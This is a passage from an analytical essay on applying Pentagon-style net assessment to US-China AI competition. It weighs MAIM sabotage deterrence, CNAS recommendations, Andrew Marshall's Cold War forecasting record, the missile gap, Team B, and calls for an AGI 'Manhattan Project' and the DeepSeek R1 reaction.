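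MAIM is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests, as critics at RAND argued soon after publication. A nuclear power can wait until it has been attacked before retaliating, but under MAIM a government has to act before its rival succeeds, relying on intelligence that may be wrong. That is closer to bombing a country's unfinished nuclear programme than to deterring a nuclear attack.

David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warned that if the trigger is AI that rapidly improves itself, a rival might see it too late, so governments would need to agree on earlier and clearer limits. Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with less computing power than outsiders had assumed. A dangerous project might therefore not need an unusually large data centre, which makes the problem harder. Sabotage might also only delay a developer that had copied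 its model elsewhere.

Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, have replied that deterrence has worked before without perfectly clear limits, and that spies could learn a lot about a large AI project. Both points are reasonable, but vague limits work best when each side would rather wait than strike. A government that expected its rival to gain permanent dominance within months would not want to wait.

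Endorsing MAIM would also be awkward for Washington, because the first project to alarm a rival would probably be American. American companies are ahead, and Beijing is probably not racing to AGI as they are. By endorsing MAIM, the American government would be accepting that China had grounds to attack data centres in Texas or Tennessee.

### The recommendations in "Superpowers and AGI"

*Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published in August 2026, starts from a more modest view of what AGI would do for its owner. It argues that neither country would automatically dominate by building AGI, because the country that built it would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence. AGI could shift the balance through economic growth, control of information, new military capabilities and political upheaval. CNAS also includes a large-scale loss of control, so it doesn't treat every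 consequence of AGI as a gain for one side.

Some of its nine recommendations would be sensible under almost any diagnosis. It calls for the United States to balance near-term and long-term bets on AI, track progress towards AGI better, and cushion the effects on society. It also calls for the United States to offer other countries AI that is compatible with democracy while limiting the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure.

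Other recommendations depend on the rivalry being intense. CNAS wants to keep American resources and technology from helping Chinese AI, and to run an exercise on when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI. It also wants the government to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China develops it first. A stolen model could have faults its developers missed, and a government rushing to catch up might not look for them.

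CNAS also recommends talks with China and says that policymakers must manage the tension between rivalry and coordination. Trump and Xi had told their representatives in May 2026 to set up a channel for discussing AI. Exercises and talks can coexist, as they did in the Cold War, but Chinese officials who learned of an American exercise on stopping their AGI programme might well hide more of it. The exercise is easier to defend if its players are free to conclude that the United States should not intervene. That conclusion is a serious possibility given CNAS's premise that AGI does not automatically bring dominance, because stopping a country from building it may then not be worth an attack.

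### A test for a competitive strategy

Before recommending any of these strategies, an official should ask which premise in the diagnosis supports it and how confident the assessor was in that premise. The official should then ask what the rival will do next, given its habits and internal politics, and continue the forecast at least through Blue's response. The forecast also needs to include Blue's companies, allies and armed services, as Weinberger's planners discovered.

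Finally, *does pressure on the rival raise the danger for both?* Air defences cannot attack another country's cities, so encouraging Moscow to buy more of them was fairly safe. Schlesinger also backed the MX, a missile accurate enough to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos. Balzer counts it as another success because Moscow had to pay for mobile missiles that were harder to hit. But until those were ready, the MX gave Soviet leaders more reason to fire early in a crisis.

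In AI, pressure could make a rival cut corners on safety, as formal models of racing suggest. The answers below are judgments that new evidence could change.

| Strategy | Premise it needs | Rival's likely next move | Added danger for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping bombers | American bombers affect Soviet air defence budgets | Buy more air defences | Low |
| Chip controls | A delay of a few years matters more than a stronger Chinese chip industry | Subsidise local chips, smuggle, restrict rare earths | Moderate, if China hurries or retaliates |
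| Threatened sabotage | Superintelligence brings dominance or disaster, and rivals can see it coming | Hide and disperse projects, threaten American data centres | High |
| Preparing to steal AGI | China might get there first, and a copy would be usable | Tighten secrecy | Moderate, and high if the stolen system is misaligned |

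## How well the Pentagon office's long-range judgments held up

Most of the Office's assessments are still secret, so outsiders can check only a small part of its record. Michael Desch, a political scientist at Notre Dame, wrote in The National Interest in December 2014 that the Office had produced roughly 25 net assessments. The government had declassified one of them, Krepinevich's 1992 report.

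The Pentagon has since released a letter and paper that Marshall sent to a congressional committee in September 1975 (the case number suggests the release was requested in fiscal 2015). They give his view of Soviet military spending in his own words, but they are not a full assessment. Some figures from the Office's 1978 assessment of the European balance have also become public.

Much of the praise comes from people who worked for Marshall. Krepinevich and Watts, both former members of his staff, wrote *The Last Warrior* (2015), an admiring history of his ideas. According to Desch, their think tank, CSBA, reportedly got about 40 per cent of its budget, almost $3 million a year, from the Office. Brian Maue, an air force officer, admits in a warm review of the book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* that secrecy keeps readers from checking most of Marshall's influence directly. He then concludes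 from the book's evidence, which Krepinevich and Watts chose, that Marshall was as influential as they suggest.

Schutte reports that two of Marshall's longtime associates, one of them Watts, spent years getting papers from his career declassified. Outsiders can therefore check more, but Marshall's admirers have had a large say in what they can read. Desch's article is a polemic, so it needs checking too.

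Supporters often fail to distinguish three claims: that the Office was right, that it was right earlier than others, and that its work changed decisions. Suppose local fishermen notice Brenne's new hulls, and a year later Aldmark's assessor warns that Brenne is building ships. The assessor is right but late, and if the minister had already ordered more ships, the warning did not change that decision.

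### The Soviet defence burden

Krepinevich and Watts suggest that Marshall's most important contribution in the last decade of the Cold War may have been his pursuit of an accurate figure for the Soviet Union's defence burden, the share of its economic output that went to its armed forces.

A country's military burden is the share of its output that it spends on its forces, and estimates of either the spending or the output can be wrong. If a country is thought to produce 100 and spend 12 on its forces, its estimated burden is 12 per cent. If it really produces only 50, its burden is 24 per cent. Its forces are equally strong in both cases, but with the higher burden it may be less able to keep paying for them.

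The CIA had to estimate what Moscow spent. Its analysts counted Soviet weapons and troops, and for many items they estimated the cost in the United States and converted dollars into roubles. If a warship would cost $100 million in an American yard, an analyst who thinks a Soviet yard needs 0.4 roubles for each dollar of American cost will record 40 million roubles. Using 0.8 roubles per dollar doubles the estimate to 80 million.

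In the paper released by the Office of the Secretary of Defense (1975), Marshall argued that the CIA's conversion rates were too low because the agency overestimated the efficiency of Soviet arms factories. The CIA had just found from published Soviet cost data that the basic structure of large warships cost more than twice its estimate. Other intelligence suggested that total Soviet defence spending in several years was about twice the American estimates, though the Soviet totals included some items that the CIA left out.

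He also thought the CIA was missing real costs. Moscow sent its best scientists to military research and put some civilian factories in remote places partly for defence reasons. Forces in the Soviet Far East cost perhaps 50% more than forces elsewhere. A recent review had found about 600,000 military personnel whom earlier estimates had missed.

Marshall concluded that defence probably took 10 to 20 per cent of Soviet output, compared with 6 to 8 per cent in past CIA studies. He noted that the CIA was already much less sure of its figure. Eight months later, in May 1976, the agency published a large revision, which Noren describes in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, a retrospective for the agency.

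| CIA estimate (1970 prices) | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 1970 | 29 billion roubles | 40–50 billion roubles |
| Spending in 1975 | 34 billion roubles | 55–60 billion roubles |
| Growth per year | 3% | 4–5% |
| Share of output | Under 8% | 11–13% |

The revision changed the CIA's estimate of Soviet military spending much more than its estimate of Soviet output. If output in 1975 was, for illustration, 450 billion roubles, then raising spending from 34 billion to between 55 and 60 billion raises the military's share from 7.6 per cent to about 12 to 13 per cent. Noren says about 90 per cent of the increase came from a better understanding of Soviet prices and costs. The CIA had learned that the army it already knew about was more expensive, not that it was larger.

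### How large was the Soviet economy?

The CIA also compared Soviet and American output, and here the choice of currency mattered a great deal. For 1955 it put Soviet output at 26.8 per cent of American output when it valued both in roubles, but at 53.4 per cent when it valued both in dollars. Each country tends to make more of what it can produce cheaply, so it looks larger at the other country's prices. The agency usually quoted the geometric mean:

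√(26.8 × 53.4) ≈ 37.8 per cent

Later papers gave 60 per cent for 1976 and 55 per cent for 1983. The 1983 figure comes from a 1984 study that called its ratios an upper bound, partly because analysts could not fully allow for the poor quality of Soviet goods.

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan complained in 1990 that the CIA had overestimated the Soviet economy, he thought by a factor of about three. If spending was 14 per cent of estimated output and actual output was a third of the estimate, the burden would be 42 per cent, assuming the spending figure was right.

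But that calculation mixes two kinds of error. Marshall's paper explains that a burden is meaningful only if analysts value both spending and output at the country's own prices. Overstating Soviet output when converting it into dollars does not change a share calculated in roubles. A smaller Soviet economy therefore implies a heavier burden only if the rouble figure for output was also too high.

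The CIA's later estimates, in 1982 prices, put the burden at 14 to 16 per cent between 1960 and 1990, about twice its old figure and in the middle of Marshall's range. The estimates are not independent confirmation from Soviet accounts, and using earlier prices would lower the share a little. Still, Marshall was right that the old estimate was much too low. His range was wide, running from slightly below the CIA's revised figure to well above it, but he was open about his uncertainty.

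His claim to have been first is weaker. He beat the CIA's published revision by eight months, partly by using the CIA's new findings, and in his paper he credits independent analysts who already thought Soviet arms production was less efficient than officials assumed.

### Desch's defence of the CIA

Desch says the CIA was less wrong than Krepinevich and Watts claim. He cites a CIA study which found that the agency's publications had made clear by the mid-1970s that the Soviet Union would not become the world's leading economy. He also says Marshall relied on CIA figures when they suited him. In 1991 Marshall wrote to the agency that its estimates of Soviet defence programmes had been "the major foundation" for his comparison of military investment. The agency had been sending him such material for years, including its *Preliminary Dollar Cost Comparisons of Soviet and US Defense Activities*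 (1975), which reached him about six weeks after his letter to Congress.

Desch also charges that Marshall consistently and wrongly thought the Soviets used their resources more efficiently than the Americans did. The 1975 paper shows that Marshall did not consistently hold this view. He accepted that Soviet arms factories were probably more efficient than Soviet civilian ones, but he argued that the CIA had exaggerated the difference and had also overrated the Soviet arms factories relative to American factories.

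The same letter gives Desch some support. Marshall told Congress that the CIA's dollar comparisons understated the size of the Soviet military effort. He also wrote that new Soviet weapons were much more capable, so people should stop thinking of Soviet forces as large but second-rate. The two claims are compatible, but in his view Moscow was both spending more than the CIA thought, which makes it look strained, and getting more for its money, which makes it look dangerous.

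The CIA made its worst mistake about Soviet spending after the revision. Soviet weapons purchases stopped growing in about 1975, but the agency kept reporting that total military spending was rising by 4 to 5 per cent a year. It announced a correction only in 1983, despite strong resistance from its own senior officials and from the Defense Department, where President Reagan's military build-up was accelerating.

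Marshall told Congress in 1975 that the CIA's figures for the level of Soviet effort were doubtful but that the general trend seemed reliable. That was sensible, since an error that affects every year equally doesn't change the trend. It stopped being good advice almost at once, because the actual trend changed and the analysts kept projecting the old one.

### Who saw the Soviet decline?

According to *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, Marshall believed that the Soviet economy could not support its military spending and that collapse was inevitable. But in 1972 he had called the competition "endless" for planning purposes. The two views are compatible if he expected the Soviet Union to fail but did not know when. Desch asks why Marshall felt such urgency about the competition if he knew how weak the Soviet Union was.

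Other people had noticed the Soviet Union's economic trouble much earlier, before the Office existed. Trachtenberg (2018), in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War*, quotes Rush Greenslade, the CIA's leading expert on the subject, who wrote in 1966 that the Soviet slowdown was "now a well-known story". A Harvard economist called it a "very familiar fact" the same year. The CIA had found that the productivity of Soviet industry grew by nearly 5 per cent a year from 1954 to 1960, but by only about 2 per cent a year from 1961 to 1963. President Johnson sent officials to European capitals to explain the agency's low estimate of Soviet growth in 1963.

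Trachtenberg's evidence counters the charge that Western economists missed the Soviet slowdown, but it bears less on Moynihan's complaint that they had the size of the economy wrong. The National Interest's *The CIA Vindicated* also defends the intelligence agencies' record in the 1980s, arguing that they fully understood that the Soviet system was in trouble. But in July 1984 the CIA thought there was little chance that the slowdown would bring widespread unrest or significant liberalisation by 1990, and both happened.

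Even a perfect estimate of the defence burden might not have helped predict the Soviet collapse. By the CIA's later figures, defence took 24 per cent of Soviet output in 1951 and only 14 to 16 per cent in the decades before the collapse. If a heavy burden were enough to bring down the state, the state should have fallen under Stalin. Marshall's 1975 paper offers a partial explanation: leaders may find the same share harder to bear when they cannot meet their other goals. That fits the 1980s, when growth was slow and consumers wanted more.

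Economists have other explanations for the Soviet collapse, too. Harrison (2002), in *Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy*, argues that the economy looked stable until it collapsed, and that a wave of strikes in 1989 set off the collapse. Noren puts more weight on Mikhail Gorbachev's half-finished reforms and on bad luck, such as the fall in energy prices after 1985. An assessor in 1980 could not have known about the strikes, the reforms or the fall in energy prices, even with every Soviet budget figure.

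Marshall deserves some credit for funding research that reflected badly on American analysts. He sponsored interviews with former Soviet officials, which the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* summarises. The study found that the Americans had underestimated how far the defence industry, rather than the high command, drove the Soviet build-up, and had therefore exaggerated Moscow's aggressive intentions. Marshall was not entirely persuaded about the industry's role, which is odd because he had spent years telling analysts to study Soviet bureaucracies.

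### The revolution in military affairs

The 1992 report was a fairly good forecast. It was right about American forces and wrong mainly about how soon other countries would follow. The original idea came from Soviet officers, but Marshall took it seriously early.

In 1999 he wrote that analysts still had no framework for estimating the effects of information warfare, meaning attacks on an enemy's data and communications. Desch treats this as hedging, but it reads more like an honest admission. Without such a framework, the Office could not have given officials a well-supported answer about how much to spend on these attacks.

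The Office expected rivals to copy American methods, and one of those rivals, China, was studying the Office's ideas. Schutte quotes General Chen Zhou, the main author of several Chinese defence white papers, who said of Marshall, "We translated every word he wrote." China had other reasons to modernise, including Iraq's defeat in 1991, so Marshall's influence was probably modest. But if a rival reads a forecast and acts on it, the forecast is not fully independent of its outcome.

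Desch doubts that China's forces are a good example of the revolution. He thinks their strategy looks more like that of weaker powers in the past, which looked for cheap ways to frustrate a stronger enemy. The two descriptions overlap, since a missile that keeps aircraft carriers away from China's coast is both an accurate long-range weapon and a cheap way to counter expensive ships.

### China and Asia

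The largest claim supporters make for the Office is that it anticipated today's rivalry with China by several decades. CNAS's *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), written after the defence secretary ordered the Office's closure, says that few people in Washington saw China as a future threat in the 1990s. It argues that the Office's analysts concluded that China was intent on building the means to overturn the American-led order.

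The 1992 report held up less well because it ranked Germany and Japan ahead of China as likely competitors. It was roughly right about when China would become a competitor, as the build-up of missiles facing Taiwan showed, but an official who planned around its ranking would have prepared for the wrong rivals. The Office may well have moved China up later in the decade, and dated papers from those years would show when.

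CNAS also combines a claim about capability with one about intent. China's military power has plainly grown. Experts still dispute whether Beijing means to overturn the international order or mainly to dominate its region and keep American forces away from Taiwan, and counting missiles cannot resolve that question.

Desch replies that many other strategists reached the same conclusion about China without Marshall's help. He and CNAS could both be right, because a view can be rare in Washington and still have many supporters. Another reason for caution is that the Office had a research budget of roughly $20 million and paid for many outside studies. With so many guesses on file, some were bound to look prescient later, and admirers remember those.

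Krepinevich and Watts also credit Marshall with urging the United States to shift its attention towards Asia. That advice has held up, since the United States and China now compete mainly in Asia, although wars in Ukraine and the Middle East have kept drawing American attention elsewhere. It is harder to say how much of the idea was his. *Discriminate Deterrence* (1988), the report of a government commission on long-term strategy, lists him as one of six chairmen of its working groups, so he shares credit for it with others. Washington announced its turn to Asia only in 2011, when China's growth was already obvious.

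### Terrorism and the internet

Desch says Marshall's preoccupation with China and the military revolution led him to ignore terrorism before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Office usually compared the armed forces of rival states, but this is a poor excuse for neglecting al-Qaeda, even if a defender could argue that the Office was set up for that purpose and that terrorism was someone else's job. The first of Marshall's four questions was whether there was a problem, and Bracken advises assessors to look for important problems that others neglect. However, the criticism is as hard to verify as the praise, because most of the Office's work is secret and Desch cannot show that nobody there studied terrorism.

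The internet is another likely miss. Stephen Lukasik, who once directed ARPA, the Pentagon agency that built the internet's forerunner, says the Office turned down his proposal to study how the internet would affect security. This is only his account, and any research office turns down some good ideas. Marshall was thinking about information warfare by 1999, but his remarks that year suggest that the Office had not got far with it, and the internet was already in ordinary use by then.

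In neither case was the danger a rival country's armed forces. Al-Qaeda had no fleet to count, and the internet was a civilian technology that made all its users, including Americans, more vulnerable. An office that starts by choosing a Blue side and a Red side to compare can easily overlook such dangers.

### Did the work change decisions?

Marshall usually reported directly to the defence secretary and kept his job for more than 40 years under both parties, which suggests that powerful people valued him. Maue adds that several former secretaries praised him and that President George W. Bush gave him a medal.

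None of this shows that an assessment changed a particular decision. Desch searched the memoirs of the defense secretaries Marshall served and found only two mentions of him. Harold Brown's was perfunctory, while Donald Rumsfeld praised Marshall's thinking on the Soviet threat in the 1970s and on military technology in the 2000s. Memoirs are a crude test because politicians prefer to describe their own ideas, but a decisive adviser would probably appear more often.

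The Soviet estimates show how hard it is to assign credit. In 1977 Brown told the CIA that its reports were the basis of the economic comparisons his department used. Noren attributes the 1976 revision to an unusually large body of new information. Marshall's complaints may have made the agency quicker to use it, but Noren's account does not establish this.

Maue reports that the Office studied the Soviet wish for scientific certainty in war and concluded that even a missile defence that was 15 per cent effective would strengthen deterrence. That finding supported Reagan's missile defence programme, but Reagan had his own reasons for wanting it. Since the Soviet Union never attacked, nobody can tell whether the 15 per cent figure was right.

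Rumsfeld's praise is better evidence that Marshall's ideas about technology reached someone who could act on them. Desch connects those ideas to the enthusiasm for high-tech warfare that preceded the badly handled occupation of Iraq. If Desch is right, the Office changed decisions, though not always for the better. Krepinevich and Watts say that Marshall privately doubted the plans for that war, which would mean that Rumsfeld listened to him about weapons but not about Iraq.

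| Judgment | Was it right? | Was it early? | Did it change decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet defence burden of 10–20%, 1975 | Yes, though the range was wide | Slightly ahead of the CIA's published revision | Perhaps by pressing the CIA |
| Eventual Soviet collapse | Yes, but with no known date | No, for the economic slowdown | Unclear |
| Revolution in military affairs, 1992 | Mostly, but other countries were slower to change | Early in Washington, after the Soviets | Probably, through Rumsfeld |
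| China as a military rival, 1990s | Yes on capability, disputed on intent | Disputed | Unclear |
| Asia as the main arena | Yes | Uncertain without dated papers | Unproven |
| Terrorism before 2001 | Apparently missed | No | No |
| The internet's effect on security | Apparently missed | No | No |

### How far to trust the method on AI

Seven judgments in 42 years are too few to establish a success rate, especially when friends and critics chose which ones to discuss. None of them concerned a technology that changes as fast as AI. On this record, an official has little reason to trust a 20-year AI forecast just because a net assessor made it.

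The method deserves more trust as a way to find bad measures. Marshall's best-documented success came from asking how analysts had converted dollars into roubles, and AI estimates depend on similar conversions. To judge which developers could match a model, for example, analysts often start by estimating the computing power used to train it. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote that such estimates for Claude have usually been too high, though that is the company's own account. An assessor should identify the conversion that most affects the result, then look for a case where the true figure is known. For Chinese AI, that could be a model whose developer has disclosed which chips it used and for how long.

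Near the end of his life, Marshall returned to the problem in *Assessing Sustainability of Command Economies and Totalitarian Regimes* (Marshall and Shulsky, 2018). Marshall and Shulsky warn that elaborate calculations can look objective and precise even when the data are poor or manipulated. They advise analysts to consider the motives of whoever supplied the data and to keep looking for new sources, even subjective ones. An analyst assessing progress toward China's AI adoption targets would ask what local officials gain by reporting success, then talk to the engineers and nurses who are supposed to be using the systems.

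The CIA took seven years to notice that Soviet weapons purchases had stopped growing, which is the most worrying precedent. Seven years before December 2026, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-3. An AI assessor who took that long to notice a change in trend would be describing a competition that no longer existed, so every trend in an assessment needs a date for rechecking it.

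## Guarding against threat inflation and untestable claims

Rechecking a trend helps only if the assessor has said in advance what would count as a mistake. Critics of net assessment doubt that its practitioners do this and also suspect them of exaggerating threats.

Critics charge that assessors who look for rivalry will find it and exaggerate it. *Threat inflation* means presenting a danger as larger or more certain than the evidence supports, and it can happen without anyone lying. An office that exists to study competitors has little reason to report that a country isn't one, and officials who want a bigger budget will remember its most alarming findings. Desch writes in The National Interest that Marshall "consistently pushed his insights to their most hawkish extremes".

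The other charge is that nobody can show a diagnosis to be wrong if it describes an endless competition, stays secret, and gives no dates or probabilities. Suppose Aldmark's assessor writes that Brenne will remain a serious rival. If Brenne builds ships, the assessor was right, but if it scraps them, the assessor can still say that Brenne is saving money for a later challenge. Philosophers call such a claim unfalsifiable. Desch suggests that Marshall's approach may have lasted because it was so "oracular and nebulous". An assessor can also explain anything a rival does by drawing on two opposing ideas. Desch adds that Marshall first criticised the idea that arms races run on action and reaction, then declared in 1999 that "every action creates a reaction".

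Threat inflation and untestability are separate problems. A badly inflated forecast can be easy to check, and a warning can be roughly right even though it is too vague to test. The Cold War provides examples of both.

### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, many Americans feared that the Soviets would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, from the Arms Control Association, gives the main forecasts and the number of Soviet missiles in service at the end of 1960.

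| Forecast | Soviet missiles expected in 1960 | Actual number | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, late 1957 | 500 | 2 | 250 times |
| CIA, late 1957 | 100 | 2 | 50 times |
| CIA, early 1960 | 36 | 2 | 18 times |

The CIA also expected the Soviet Union to have 100 intercontinental missiles by the middle of 1961. Day's *Of myths and missiles* puts the real number at four, probably for that year. According to the history blog Weapons and Warfare, a national estimate of September 1961 cut the figure from 140–200 to 10–25, which was still too high. Throughout these years, the United States had at least as many such missiles in service as the Soviet Union.

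Poor evidence caused much of the error. The CIA had few well-placed spies in the Soviet Union, and *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird, 2013) credits the U-2 spy plane and the Corona satellites with the breakthrough. But poor evidence alone would have produced some underestimates too. Analysts were projecting how many missiles Moscow *could* build, and politicians compared that number with how many the United States planned to build. The Pentagon did not begin telling Congress how many Moscow would probably build until January 1960.

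The Air Force and some politicians also gained from high estimates. The Air Force, whose estimates were consistently the highest, wanted missiles and bombers of its own. John F. Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1960 presidential campaign, although Eisenhower's officials had given him lower figures. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he was exaggerating, he replied that the important thing was that Americans believed in Soviet power. An assessor who takes a rival's boasts at face value may be helping the rival.

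Marshall had a small part in this. Desch reports that he was a consultant to the Gaither Committee, the presidential panel whose alarming November 1957 report added to the scare, and that he helped Kennedy's campaign in his spare time. Marshall had seen secret intelligence on Soviet nuclear forces that most of his RAND colleagues had not, and Desch thinks he should have known from it that the missile gap was a myth. That seems too confident, since the CIA had at least as much access and still expected 36 missiles in early 1960. Desch also quotes no statement by Marshall endorsing the inflated numbers. Marshall's admirers point out that he challenged worst-case estimates of Soviet conventional forces in Europe.

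Bracken describes how RAND unintentionally inflated the threat from Soviet bombers. Secrecy rules kept its analysts from learning that the bombers had bad engines. More honest analysts would have made the same mistake, so the remedy was access to the facts. The Air Force's missile estimates also needed review by someone who would not gain from a high number.

### Team B

By the mid-1970s some of President Ford's outside advisers thought the CIA and other intelligence agencies were underrating Soviet nuclear forces. In 1976 the CIA's director, George Bush, agreed to let three teams of outsiders study the same secret evidence the agencies had. Two teams took technical questions, and the third, led by the historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives. People usually call this third team Team B.

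Team B's report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states that the team's members were chosen because they took a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. They had at most twelve weeks to do the work. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) concluded that the choice of members had predetermined the outcome.

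| What Team B wrote in 1976 | What later became clear |
|---|---|
| Earlier American estimates of Soviet military spending were far too low | True, and the CIA had already raised them that May |
| Perhaps 500 Backfire bombers would leave the factory by early 1984 | The usual later count for 1984 is about 235 |
| Civilian needs would not limit Soviet nuclear forces in the foreseeable future | Soviet weapons purchases had stopped growing in about 1975 |
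| Moscow might already be using new ways to detect American submarines | No such working system has come to light |
| The threat might reach a peak between 1980 and 1983 | Hard to test, because the team did not say what a peak would look like |
| Soviet leaders were firmly committed to world domination | Not testable as written |

The Backfire forecast was wrong by a factor of two, but it was a good kind of forecast because it gave a number and a date. The claim about a peak gave dates but nothing to observe. That claim resembled a wider fear of the time. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) notes that some intelligence projections gave the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 warheads on its land-based intercontinental missiles by the mid-1980s. The Soviet Union actually had fewer than half that many.

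The submarine claim shows most clearly how a belief can become immune to evidence. The Soviets had spent heavily on research into detecting submarines by means other than sound, but American intelligence had seen no such equipment in service. Team B found this absence "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might have deployed the equipment already. The absence should have lowered the team's estimate of that likelihood, or left it about the same if the Soviets were very good at hiding things. Team B had a better point about the official estimate, which nearly ruled out Soviet success for ten years on evidence everyone agreed was thin.

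Team B also treated high military spending as proof that the armed forces could have whatever they wanted, when it could equally have been a sign of an economy under strain. The CIA also failed to notice that weapons purchases had stopped growing, so hawks were not the only ones to make this mistake.

People still disagree about the Team B exercise. The encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes the scholar Raymond Garthoff, who found that virtually all of the team's criticisms proved wrong. That judgment is too sweeping, given what the team wrote about spending. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) praises the team for exposing mirror-imaging among the CIA's analysts. That warning was sound, but Team B inferred too much from it. Soviet leaders could think differently from Americans without planning to fight and win a nuclear war. The Senate committee declined to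 judge who was right about the Soviet Union, though it found that the two technical teams had been useful.

Marshall was not a member of Team B. Its report thanks him as one of six experts who briefed it, so Desch's statement that he "contributed" is true but easy to misread. The report also says that it is nothing like a net assessment, because it hardly considers American forces. Team B is therefore better evidence about choosing panel members for their opinions than about Marshall's method. The Senate committee asked for reliable net assessments as part of the remedy.

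### The call for an AGI "Manhattan Project"

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, released its *2024 Report to Congress*. The report's top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It called for long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they would need. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, including Aaron Friedberg, a former protégé of Marshall's.

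Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The nearly 800-page report mentions AGI only where it recommends building it. Its chapter on technology, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), finds that the United States leads in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, and that China is having "mixed success". It cites an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. On China's aims, it describes a 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and an initiative to spread AI through the economy.

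This differs from the missile gap because the commission did not claim that China was ahead. Any inflation concerned Beijing's intentions. The chapter's best support for its claim about those intentions is that China has run crash programmes before, including the one that built its atomic bomb in 1964. That shows Beijing can organise such a project, but the chapter gives no evidence that it had started one for AGI.

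The target was also unclear. The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive work, then added that they would surpass the sharpest humans at every task. A system that only equalled people would meet only the first part of this definition, so officials could not be sure when the race was over.

In March 2026 the same commission published *Two Loops*, which has a different emphasis. It describes a Chinese strategy of releasing open models and using AI throughout manufacturing, which produces industrial data that China can collect without the best chips. Beijing could be doing this and also racing to AGI, but the commission should tell readers whether it now thinks such a race is more or less likely than it did in 2024.

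### DeepSeek and the people who promote the race

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model whose reasoning rivalled that of one of OpenAI's best. A week later, Nvidia's market value fell by nearly $600 billion in a day. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment".

Like Sputnik, R1 was a real achievement from which people drew conclusions it did not support. It was good evidence that a Chinese company could come within months of the frontier, and anyone who had assumed a lead of several years needed to change their mind. But it revealed little about the Chinese government's plans. Many people also repeated a training cost of under $6 million, which covered only the final training run of an earlier DeepSeek model and left out the research behind it.

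American officials used R1 to support policies they already wanted. According to Transformer, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said R1 proved Trump right to cancel President Biden's AI rules. Randall Schriver, a member of the commission, told Axios that the timing was "really quite helpful" as the government considered tighter export controls. If the same event can justify both looser domestic rules and tighter export controls, it is probably of little use in choosing between policies.

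Companies had been promoting the idea of a race for years. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer repeats, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions in public money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. When the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Opponents of a California bill on safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead, and a group funded by Meta ran advertisements with a similar message.

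The companies wanted different policies. Anthropic cited China when it asked for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, said that America would win by sharing its technology with the world. At least one of them must be wrong about what the competition requires. Transformer has interests too. Its author was also writing an academic paper against the race story, and its main funder has supported some of the research groups it describes.

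The race story may still be true, since a company can profit from a true warning. But companies can profit from it either way, so ten of them repeating it are not ten independent pieces of evidence. An assessor should trace each claim back to someone with first-hand evidence from China. Altman had no obvious way of knowing what Beijing was building in 2017, although he knew a great deal about OpenAI's own work.

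### Missed warnings and worst cases

The main reply to the charge of threat inflation is that underrating a danger can be far worse. Bracken cites British governments in the 1930s, which made a series of small, convenient decisions while refusing to acknowledge the danger from Hitler. He also recalls that nearly everyone badly misjudged Japan in 1941, and many people died as a result. He says that "to get an estimate wrong, there has to be an estimate", and he thinks large organisations often have none.

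That is a good reason to study dangers early, but it does not justify exaggerating them. An official who hears every danger described as extreme cannot tell which to deal with first. Exaggeration can also damage trust, as exaggerated claims of a missile gap probably made later warnings less credible.

A second reply is that planners can assume a worst case to be safe, without predicting that it will happen. Michael Kuiken, who proposed the AGI project to the commission, defended it to Axios on these grounds. He had told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to count on intelligence agencies to warn them. Marshall's "endless" competition was also a planning assumption.

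People often make such assumptions sensibly, as when they insure a house that will probably never burn down. But buying insurance does not make a fire more likely, whereas a rival may respond to a crash programme with one of its own. Suppose a Chinese crash programme would do the United States 30 units of harm, or 10 if the United States had its own programme, which costs 1 unit to run.

| American choice | Chance of a Chinese programme | Expected cost |
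|---|---|---|
| No programme | 10% | 0.1 × 30 = 3 |
| Programme, and Beijing does not react | 10% | 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 |
| Programme, and Beijing reacts | 30% | 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 |

With these invented numbers, the American programme is worthwhile only if it keeps the chance of a Chinese one below 20 per cent. Worst-case planners therefore still need to estimate how likely the worst case is and how much their plan would change that likelihood. Senator Gary Hart made a related point in his separate comments on Team B. He saw value in worst-case analysis, but he wanted the official estimate to include a best judgment of what would actually happen.

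### Underrating AI is different from overrating China

A third reply is that alarm about AI is safer than caution because many people have expected too little from it. Their underestimates are a good reason to take forecasts of rapid progress seriously, but they provide very little evidence about who is ahead.

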